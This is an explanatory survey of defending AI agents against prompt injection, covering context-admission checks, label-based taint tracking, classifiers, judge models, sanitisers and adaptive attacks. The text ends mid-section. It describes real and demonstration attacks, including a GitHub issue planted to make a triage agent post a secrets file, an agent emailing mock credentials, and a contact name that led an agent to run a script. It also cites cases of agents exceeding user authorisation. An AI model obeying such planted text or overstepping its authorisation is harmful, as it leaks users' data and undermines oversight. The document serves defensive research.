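# Prompt injection defence by checking what enters a model's context, and the limits of taint tracking

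## How planted instructions reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), a system that continues text, use software tools for tasks such as searching the web, opening files, sending emails or changing code. Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user has never met, and some of them may write text to steer the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and notes that the security foundation OWASP ranks the attack first among the risks to LLM applications.

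Two kinds of defence deal with the flow of text through an agent. Admission checks control whether content may enter the model's context, and in what form. Taint tracking records how untrusted and how secret the model's inputs have been, and blocks sensitive actions accordingly. What each can do depends on how text gets into the agent.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine:

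1. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The program sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

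The context is all the text a model reads when it produces its next output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so each output depends on everything that came before. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and a planted instruction that arrives with the second call is still in the context at the fiftieth. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this persistence a critical aspect of the attack. Compaction replaces the earlier turns of a long session with a summary, but the summary may still include the instruction's content.

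The model only outputs tokens in the form of a tool call, and the surrounding application is responsible for executing or refusing the call (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent program stores each message with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The program then joins the messages into a single string, with markers that show where each role's text begins. Before the model processes the string, software converts it into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Developers train models to give more weight to some roles than to others. For example, a model should treat text from a tool as information and not follow instructions in it. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

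In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the query separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. David C argues that LLMs allow no equivalent, because a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a term based on the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that an unprivileged outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. He thinks prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection does.

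Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the problem inside models by training classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to a stretch of text. They wrapped identical training text in different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When they tested text whose style conflicted with its marker, the assigned role followed the style, so a passage in a tool result that sounded like a user's request registered as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's activations, which the makers of closed models do not normally give to outsiders, so it is less certain how well those models keep roles apart internally.

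### The attack and its entrances

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions or false data in content an agent will read, to steer the agent. In the direct form, the hostile text arrives in the user's own input. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the three parties to the indirect form as a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an external source that the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls part of the source and needs no contact with the agent. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening tool approves it.

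*AgentSys* gives three reasons why indirect injection can do more harm than direct injection. An innocent user sets it off by asking the agent to fetch something. The agent's tools extend the damage from bad text to files, code and online services. One attacker can also reach many agents by planting instructions on many pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that a malicious page can also do less visible harm by suppressing or falsifying information in what the agent tells its user.

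*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why an agent that ignored every instruction it found in data would fail at many ordinary requests. A user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill expects it to take the amount and the account from the bill, and a user who asks it to do what Alice requested in her email expects it to follow that email. Whether a sentence is information or an instruction depends on the task, and an attacker can write text that fits the task closely.

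Such text has several ways in. Weng and colleagues list six, and summaries make a seventh:

- **Tool results:** the web page, file, email or database record that a tool returns.
- **Retrieved documents:** passages that a search component selects from a collection and adds to the prompt.
- **Tool descriptions:** the text in which a tool's maker explains what the tool does. In Codex this text enters the prompt ahead of the user's request, and an outside server that supplies tools can change its list during a session.
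- **Installed skills:** packaged instructions that an agent follows for a certain kind of job.
- **Stored memory:** notes that the agent saved earlier, which can carry an injection into a later task.
- **Summaries:** the text that replaces earlier turns after compaction.
- **Messages from other agents:** an agent that has read hostile text may pass its content along.

Tests of defences tend to cover only a small part of this list. Weng and colleagues compared five earlier prompt injection benchmarks and found that four of them place attacks at a single entry point.

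### Microsoft's issue-triage agent

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published in May, contains an example that is small enough to follow in full. The agent works on GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories and where the public can report bugs by opening an "issue". It reads new issues, classifies them and can reply. Microsoft built it with its Agent Framework and a security layer named FIDES, which is based on the design by Costa and colleagues. The agent has four tools:

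| Tool | What it does | Label or limit |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Fetches the text of an issue | Returns untrusted text |
| `read_file` | Reads a file in the repository | Returns private text |
| `post_comment` | Posts a reply on a public issue | Accepts only public content |
| `write_file` | Changes a file in the repository | Refuses untrusted content |

An attacker opens a public issue that looks like a routine report of a failed build. The issue ends with a planted request to read the repository's secrets file and post the contents as a comment.

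Without a defence, the attack needs three tool calls. The agent fetches the issue, which brings the planted request into the context in the same tool result as the bug report. The model then proposes to read the secrets file, and the program reads it and adds the secrets to the context. Finally, the model proposes a comment containing the secrets, and the program posts it. Each tool has a legitimate use; the agent has `read_file`, for example, so that it can quote relevant code in its replies. Microsoft says modern models are good at resisting obvious attempts of this kind, but notes that a single mistake by the agent is enough for an attack to succeed.

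Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an earlier demonstration in which an issue in a public repository led a coding assistant to copy data out of a private one. A similar weakness led to a real incident at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. According to Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, the company introduced an issue-triage agent in December 2025 that any GitHub user could steer through the title of an issue. The triage agent could run arbitrary commands, a much broader power than any of the four tools in Microsoft's example. The weakness exposed a token for publishing Cline's software, and in February 2026 someone used the token to publish an unauthorised release, which stayed up for about eight hours. The release did little harm because it only added a legitimate program that users had not asked for.

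### Labels, sources and sinks

A source is where content comes from. A sink is an action that can do harm, such as sending, paying or writing a file. In the triage agent, `read_issue` and `read_file` bring in content from sources, while `post_comment` and `write_file` are sinks.

A label is a tag that the program attaches to content. It is stored outside the text, so an attacker cannot change it through what they write. The label records the content's integrity, meaning who could have written it, and its confidentiality, meaning who may read it. Costa and colleagues define both as sets of people. For example, a document might have Alice and Bob as its possible writers and the whole finance team as its permitted readers. Many systems use coarser values. FIDES has two levels of integrity (trusted and untrusted) and three of confidentiality (public, private, and user identity, which covers personal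 data and credentials). The planted issue is untrusted and public, and the secrets file is trusted and private.

Content is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source or if such a source influenced it. Labels record where content came from but not what its author intended, so honest and hostile bug reports from strangers both get the untrusted label.

Every label also depends on a developer's declaration, and Microsoft's pages give different defaults for when it is missing. The announcement says FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, while the documentation says untrusted and public. Forgetting a label would let a stranger's text pass as the developer's own under the first default, but would block some actions under the second.

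Each sink declares which labels it accepts, and the program checks these against a running label for everything the model has read so far. In the planted attack, the program lets the agent read the secrets file but then refuses the comment, because the context now holds private text. The example's code and walk-through check `post_comment` only for private content, although one sentence in the announcement says that FIDES refuses the comment while any untrusted content is in scope. If the check covers only private content, a hostile issue could still lead the agent to post a comment of the attacker's choosing, provided the agent has read no private file. Costa and colleagues note that a confidentiality rule does not prevent an injection, but does limit what it can leak.

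### Three places for a defence

A developer can intervene before content enters the context, while the model reads it, or before an action runs.

An admission check examines content before it enters the model's context. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey these checks, which they call input guardrails, in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. Some check where the content came from, for example against a list of permitted web addresses. Others examine the text itself and then block it, remove the suspicious part or convert everything to a fixed format. Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a model-based detector often get past it, and that lists and rules take much human effort and carry over poorly to new settings.

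Defences that act while the model reads try to change how it responds. Developers train models to rank instructions by role, or they mark passages as data so that the model is less likely to obey them. These measures lower the rate of successful attacks, but a low rate on a benchmark is weak evidence of safety. Ye and colleagues cite tests in which human attackers routinely succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

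An action gate checks each action after the model proposes it and before the program runs it. If the gate compares labels with a fixed rule, the same labels always yield the same decision, however persuasive the planted text is. David C advises designers to rely more on such safeguards than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He quotes a principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The gate still depends on labelling at entry, so if no one labelled the issue as untrusted when it came in, the gate has no basis for blocking the `write_file` call.

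### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can and cannot do. Here, the attacker writes content that the agent will read, but cannot change the agent's code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the user's messages. Costa and colleagues add that the attacker can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a request to a website, but does not directly see the exchange between the program and the model. In the triage example, the attacker can put any text into an issue and read every public comment, but cannot access the repository's private files or the labels.

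Kim and colleagues call this an external adversary and consider it the most constrained of their attacker types, but also highly realistic. They deal separately with attackers who control the user's input and those who control the agent's internals, for instance through a hidden flaw planted in the model during training.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues trust them, while Kim and colleagues and Weng and colleagues count them among the things an outside attacker may write. Trusting them is reasonable if the agent's developer wrote all its tools, but not if the agent loads tools from unknown makers, in which case a security guarantee that assumes trustworthy descriptions no longer applies. Kim and colleagues class direct tampering with an agent's memory as an internal attack, but an external attacker can also get text into memory if the agent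 reads a hostile page and saves a note about it.

A model can also cause harm without an attacker, for example by misreading a request and sending a private document to the wrong person. Microsoft therefore advises designers to assume that a mistake or an injection can trigger anything the agent can do at a user's request. A gate that checks only labels stops a forbidden transfer in either case, because its decision does not depend on why the model proposed the transfer.

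## What an admission check decides, and when

An admission check's decision can depend on three inputs:

decision = check(content, source, state)

The state covers the user's request, the actions the agent has already taken and the context's running label. Many checks ignore state and use only the source or only the content. State matters because the same content can suit one task but stop the agent from completing another. Microsoft's triage agent can safely read a private file if it only has to classify an issue, but if it still has to post a public reply, reading the file will cause that reply to be blocked.

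The check has six possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What enters the context | Example in the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The text, unchanged | The developer's own instructions |
| Admit with a label | The text, unchanged, while the program records a label outside it | An issue with the label "untrusted, public" |
| Transform | An altered version of the text | An issue title without invisible characters |
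| Replace by a reference | A name that stands for the text, which the program stores elsewhere | "Issue 17" in place of the issue's wording |
| Send to a separate context | Nothing at first; another model call reads the text and may return a limited answer | A category such as "build failure" |
| Refuse | Nothing, or a notice of the refusal | An issue from a blocked account |

A label has an effect only when an action gate later uses it to block an action. The label alone does not protect the model, which reads a labelled issue exactly as it would an unlabelled one.

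### Action gates and instructions to the model

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes both an admission check and an action gate in Google's browser agent. The admission check withholds content from websites unrelated to the task. The action gate is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only metadata about each proposed action and can veto it. Chrome also runs a classifier that scans every page for injections. It runs alongside the planning model, so it can stop an action that results from a hostile page, but it does not keep the page out of the context.

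Chrome also uses spotlighting, which tells the model to prefer user and system instructions over anything on the page. This leaves hostile text in the model's context and relies on the model to disregard it. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

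In a test by the security company Varonis, an AI agent twice gave out data despite instructions to verify senders first (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis built the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that connects to messaging services, and gave it a mailbox of synthetic business data. When an email from an outside Gmail account, supposedly from a team lead, asked for access during an invented emergency, the agent sent back mock cloud keys and database credentials. It then sent a synthetic file on 247 customers in response to a routine-sounding request. Varonis ran only four simulations, on two models, so the test doesn't give a reliable failure rate. But a program could have compared the sender's address with a staff directory before the model read the email, and the message's urgent tone would not have affected the result.

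### Why check before the text enters

The main argument for an early check is that a planted instruction stays in the context and can steer the model at every later step. If it has an independent 1% chance of success at each step, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real steps are not independent, because a model that ignored an instruction once may well keep ignoring it, but the risk still tends to grow with the length of the task. Refusing the text at entry removes the risk from all later steps.

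The program also has the most information about a text's source when the text enters the model's context. After the model has processed several texts together, it is hard to tell which of them influenced an output, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research challenge.

The check's mistakes are also more harmful because admitted text persists. A bug report might contain no commands but name the wrong component as the cause of a build failure. If the check admits it, every later output may rely on the false claim. An "untrusted" label would still let the program block some actions, but it would not stop the model from treating the claim as true. The check also has to decide before anyone knows how the agent will use the text, whereas an action gate can check the proposed payment or file change.

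Refusing content can also defeat the task. The triage agent's job is to read reports from strangers, so it couldn't do that job under a rule that refuses untrusted text. When a task needs the content, the realistic options are to label it, transform it, replace it with a reference or process it in a separate context. Most of these options still need an action gate.

### APPA's two checks

*APPA* (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra), by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), presents a security layer between an agent and its tools that makes one check before a tool runs and another on what it returns. The corresponding author works at the company Archestra.

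An APPA label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the information and t is its level of trust, such as "suspicious" or "trusted". When information with label (R, t) meets information with label (R′, t′), the combined label is:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Only people who may read both pieces may read the combination, and the lower level of trust applies to the whole. A tool call then goes through these steps:

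1. The agent proposes a call. The program looks up the label that the tool's result should carry, which the deployment's developers have declared in advance, and combines it with the context's present label. This gives the expected label, the one the context would have after the call.
2. The program tests the call's requirements against the expected label. For an email, every recipient must be among the permitted readers. It also tests any requirements about earlier actions, for example that the agent has logged a legal clearance before it sends contract terms.
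3. If the requirements hold but the result would make the label more restrictive, the agent must explicitly accept the restriction, or avoid it by reading the material in a temporary copy of its context.
4. The tool runs. The program checks the actual result before adding it to the context.

The model can safely accept a restriction even if an attacker has influenced it, because accepting one can only reduce what the agent may do later.

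The program checks the actual result because an outside service may return something other than what its developer declared. A tool that should return public data might return a private record. The program can still keep that record out of the context, but it cannot undo actions the tool has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. The check before the call therefore has to catch any such action that should not happen.

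Kravchenko and colleagues show why that check must use the expected label with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient in a single call. At the start, the context contains nothing confidential, so both internal and external readers are permitted. The ledger is for internal readers only. All the information is trusted, so only the readers matter:

| Label the program checks | Permitted readers | Recipient | Result |
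|---|---|---|---|
| Present label | internal, external | external | The call runs and the ledger leaves the company |
| Expected label | {internal, external} ∩ {internal} = internal | external | The program blocks the call before it reads or sends anything |

The present label fails here because it describes the context before the tool reads the ledger. By the time the label changes, the tool has already sent the email. If reading and sending were separate tools, the present label would be enough, because reading the ledger would restrict the label to internal readers before the agent proposed the email.

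The protection depends on an accurate declaration. If the developer had declared the combined tool's result as open to everyone, the expected label would match the current one, and the program would allow the email to be sent.

### Tools without labels

Developers often connect tools whose results nobody has labelled. Microsoft's documents, as described earlier, differ on whether to treat such results as trusted or untrusted. APPA instead records the missing part of the label as "Unknown". The program keeps the label it has established so far and a list of the sources it has yet to resolve, so "Unknown" is not a middle level between trusted and suspicious.

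Suppose the triage agent's `read_issue` tool had no label. The agent could still read and classify the issue, because those steps require no decision about trust. If it then proposed to change a file with `write_file`, which accepts only trusted content, the program would have to establish how much to trust the issue. It would do this with a cast, a procedure that the deployment's developers have approved in advance for assigning a missing label. One cast might check whether the account that opened the issue belongs to an employee. If no suitable cast existed, or the cast failed, the program would block the file change and report that it could not establish the label.

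Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. If the ceiling for public issues is "suspicious", even a mistaken classifier cannot label an issue "trusted". Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any call that passes this way would also have passed if the labels had been complete from the start. The proof assumes that each cast assigns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. If a cast assigns a label that is too permissive, it can let through calls that complete labels would have blocked, but only calls that its ceiling allows.

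This lets developers adopt APPA before they have labelled every tool. However, the program may resolve the label only after the model has read the text. It can then still block the file change, but any planted instruction is already in the context.

### Every path into the context

A check protects only the paths that lead through it. In computer security, the requirement that no request can bypass the check is called complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies it to an agent's actions by requiring a component called the reference monitor to compare each action with the security policy. The same requirement makes sense for admission, where every path that carries text into the context needs a check.

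OpenClaw's record shows how easily developers miss such paths. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 concern the context directly, but four of these describe ordinary data that reached the model unchecked. Public vulnerability databases describe flaws of the same four kinds:

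- Channel metadata: when a user connected OpenClaw to the workplace messaging service Slack, a channel's topic and description could enter the system prompt. As NVD's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) notes, this gave untrusted text a higher level of trust than it should have had.
- Log headers: a stranger who could reach OpenClaw over the network could put text in the headers of a connection request, and OpenClaw copied it into its logs. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) rates the severity as low, because the text reaches a model only if the model later reads the logs. The security company Eye Security gives the example of a user who asks OpenClaw to help debug a problem. In Eye Security's own test, OpenClaw noticed the injected text and raised an alert.
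- Link names: OpenClaw inserted the title or address of a linked resource into the prompt, where an attacker could use either field to add instructions. Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026) lists no public exploit.
- File paths: OpenClaw put the name of its working folder in the system prompt. An attacker who could get it to run in a folder with line breaks or invisible characters in its name could disrupt the structure of the prompt and add instructions.

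The study's advisory numbers for the log headers and file paths differ from those in the databases, so these may be separate reports of similar flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all four cases to developers who treated the data as information and did not consider that someone might write it to look like an instruction.

According to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the file-path flaw by transforming the path: the program now strips out control and formatting characters. This protects the prompt's structure, but a folder name containing an instruction in ordinary letters would still enter the prompt.

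In June 2026 the security company Imperva reported that OpenClaw marked web content as untrusted, but not shared contacts or the labels on location pins. OpenClaw put a contact's name and number into the prompt between angle brackets. A name could also contain angle brackets, so they did not reliably mark where the name ended. The Hacker News describes a test in which a contact's name contained an instruction to download and run a script from Imperva's server, and the agent followed it. OpenClaw's maintainers have since moved these fields into a separate channel for untrusted metadata.

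Text can also lose its label inside the agent. An outside web request could start a background run of OpenClaw, whose output reached the main session without its untrusted label and was displayed as a trusted system event. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) rates the flaw low severity because it could strengthen an injection but did not bypass the limits on tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) rates it medium. An earlier advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), covers other background output that became trusted in a similar way and could influence later turns.

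One remedy would be to send all text through a single admission function just before the program builds the prompt. Each item would need to keep its label until then. A check run only on the finished prompt could not have separated the contact's name from the text around it, for the same reason the model could not.

### Checks by account and web origin

A check by source also needs an identifier that an attacker cannot copy. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories in which OpenClaw checked a name that users could change against a list of permitted senders. On the messaging service Nextcloud Talk, for example, each account has a permanent identifier and a display name. If an operator permitted "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could send instructions to the agent. The maintainers fixed this by comparing only the permanent identifier.

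Browsers have a more reliable identifier in the web origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port that a page comes from. Their same-origin policy prevents a page from reading content that belongs to another origin. An agent that works across websites can undermine this separation. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that, in the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could use a successful injection to make the agent steal content from other sites.

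Chrome's design, which Parker described in December 2025, limits each task to two sets of origins. The agent may only read content from read-only origins, but it may read, click and type on read-writable ones. When the planning model proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether it is relevant to the user's task. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. If a page contains a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin outside both sets, the browser does not pass that frame to the model.

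Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate category for sites that the agent may read but not act on. Parker says Google planned to adjust the gating as it learned how the gating affected users' tasks. Parker gives no attack success rates for the origin check.

An origin identifies a website, not the author of each passage on it. Parker names user reviews as one place where attackers can plant instructions, and a review on a shop's page has the same origin as the shop's product description. If the user asks the agent to buy something from that shop, the origin is relevant, so the check admits both the description and the review.

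## Checks that judge the text itself

A program has to examine the wording of a page to tell a hostile review from the product description, because checking where the text came from cannot separate them. It can score the text with a trained classifier, ask a second model to judge it, or pass it through a sanitiser that deletes or rewrites suspicious parts. These checks are easy to add because they don't require changing the agent's own model.

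The simplest checks search for fixed patterns, such as a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern-matching part of his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override earlier instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler injections without such wording.

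### Trained classifiers

A classifier takes a piece of text, usually without the user's request, and returns a score for how likely the text is to be an injection. Developers train it on examples of attacks and of harmless text. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program drops the text or stops the task. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an agent receives. The tool results came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant for office work, banking and travel, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task to collect harmless results, then planted attacks and replayed the same calls. Liu counted any result that differed from its clean version as injected. A third benchmark,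 BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

For the detection figures below, Liu set each classifier's threshold so that 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark raised an alarm. The false-alarm figures use the default threshold.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo results | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
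|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team choosing a classifier by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every AgentDojo attack at this threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flags a plain message confirming a password update, giving it the maximum score. False-alarm rates were more consistent across benchmarks. Classifiers that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too.

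Liu traces the differences to the form of the training text. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it had not, so training on the instructions did not help. The Horizon-Labs classifier was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its data and any of the benchmarks. Even the good scores are upper bounds, because the attacks did not adapt to the classifier and Liu chose the thresholds on the same harmless texts used in the test.

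Classifiers can also mistake harmless text about security for attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a classifier with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts they took from public collections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. No threshold let any of the three classifiers they trained themselves keep F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the test, but many remained on the public ones.

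Shire and Kim designed these sets as stress tests, so the rates do not estimate everyday performance. Some agents, however, routinely handle such text. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, might receive an issue that reports a prompt injection flaw and quotes the attack so that developers can reproduce it.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A classifier with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one tool result in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless results. In a million results:

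| Tool results | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Catching the last attack would barely change this share. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. The share depends just as much on the assumed frequency of attacks, which may be higher for an agent that reads a public inbox.

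Long documents make the problem worse, because many classifiers can read only a short window of text at a time. If a program flags a document whenever any window raises an alarm, and the errors in different windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the false-alarm rate per window and N is the number of windows. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 overlapping windows. At 1% per window, the program would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 1 in 40,000.

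How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the program does next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scan that warns the model instead of blocking the text. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode lets it work with fewer requests for the user's approval. A detector that Anthropic calls a probe scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the context. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent can therefore still use content that was flagged by mistake. But a correctly flagged injection also enters the context, so protection depends on whether the model follows the warning.

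Auto mode also has an action gate, a classifier that never receives tool results and so is not directly exposed to text planted in them. Anthropic argues that an attack is much less likely to get past both layers than past either one alone. It gives error rates for the gate but not for the probe. The gate blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17% does not measure resistance to injection, because none of those 52 cases involved an attacker.

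### A second model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose model that receives the text along with a question or set of rules. It returns a yes or no, sometimes with reasons. It can also receive the user's request, which helps it tell an instruction the user wants followed from one that serves someone else.

Liu used two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge received the user's request and a tool result, and had to decide whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the judges caught 54% to 78% of attacks in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did, and at most 15% in BIPIA. Many of BIPIA's attacks only change how the assistant answers, for example by making it reverse the text. Liu concludes that the question given to a judge covers only some attack goals.

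Written rules can make the question more precise. In Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), *AgentWatcher*, the judge works in three steps:

1. After the agent's model proposes an action, the program uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model relies on each part of its input, to select the passages that seem to have led to the action.
2. The judge receives those passages, the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. One rule, for example, says that instructions necessary for the user's task are not an injection.
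3. The judge returns a short explanation and a verdict. If it finds an injection, it also quotes the planted instruction.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while utility fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, it left utility at 99%, whereas PIGuard reduced it to 8%. Selecting short passages also helped with long inputs. In a test on summarising government reports, direct injections succeeded 86% of the time without a defence, 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher.

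The judge takes the proposed action as input, so it runs after the text has entered the context and cannot serve as an admission check in this form. Its rules can also let attacks through. Wang and colleagues suggest treating instructions as harmless if they come from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice. This lets the agent do what Alice asked, but if someone else has taken over her account, the same rule treats their instructions as harmless.

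### Sanitisers

A sanitiser takes in a text and returns an altered version. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) aims to neutralise planted instructions while keeping as much useful information as possible. If the sanitiser makes a mistake, the agent may lose one sentence instead of the whole document.

*CommandSans* (2025) presents a model that marks individual tokens for deletion. It removes every instruction addressed to an AI system, malicious or not, so it does not need to infer the writer's intent. Its developers trained it on ordinary examples of instructions instead of collected attacks. In their own tests, it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without reducing utility.

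Broader deletion rules remove more legitimate text. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs a model to clean tool descriptions by deleting any sentence that contains a command or a word such as "must" or "should", while keeping the structured notes on a tool's inputs and outputs. If a description says that the agent must save a draft before sending a message, the model would delete that sentence, and the agent might call the tools in the wrong order.

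*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and no model. The rules remove forged role markers and substitute a placeholder for text that addresses the agent about its task. They also remove any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. This stops a common kind of payment fraud, but it also deletes genuine notices from suppliers who have changed banks. Another rule looks for the wrapper that a benchmark puts around its planted instructions, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the rules stop attacks without the wrapper.

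### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can try one wording, see whether it works and revise it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences this way, including some meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. It used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

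Four of the twelve defences were detectors. The search program received each detector's verdict and confidence score, and used them to improve its next attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful attacks did not look harmful or openly contradict the user, and one resembled a routine company policy. A detector that caught such texts would also flag many more harmless ones.

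Nasr and colleagues also defeated DataSentinel, which tests a text by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel treats the text as an injection. The attack evaded the test in every case and still made the main model do a task other than the one assigned. It did so by redefining the terms of the original task instead of openly replacing it.

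An outside attacker would not normally see a detector's confidence score, so these figures describe a strong opponent. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave the attacker much less. The attacker did not know which defence the agent used and learned only how often each injection succeeded. A language model proposed new versions over six rounds. The results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and relatively weak model, were:

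| Defence | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (sanitiser) | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Without a defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so all three still helped. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced utility by a quarter to a half on every model. The results depended heavily on the agent's model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack almost never worked even with no defence, so a low attack success rate there would be weak evidence that a filter works.

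Sometimes an attacker does not need to adapt to the detector. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tested a detector that examined the agent's outgoing tool requests, while the hostile text arrived in tool results. Every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded, although the tests were small, with eight runs per combination.

### A limit on any filter that sees only text

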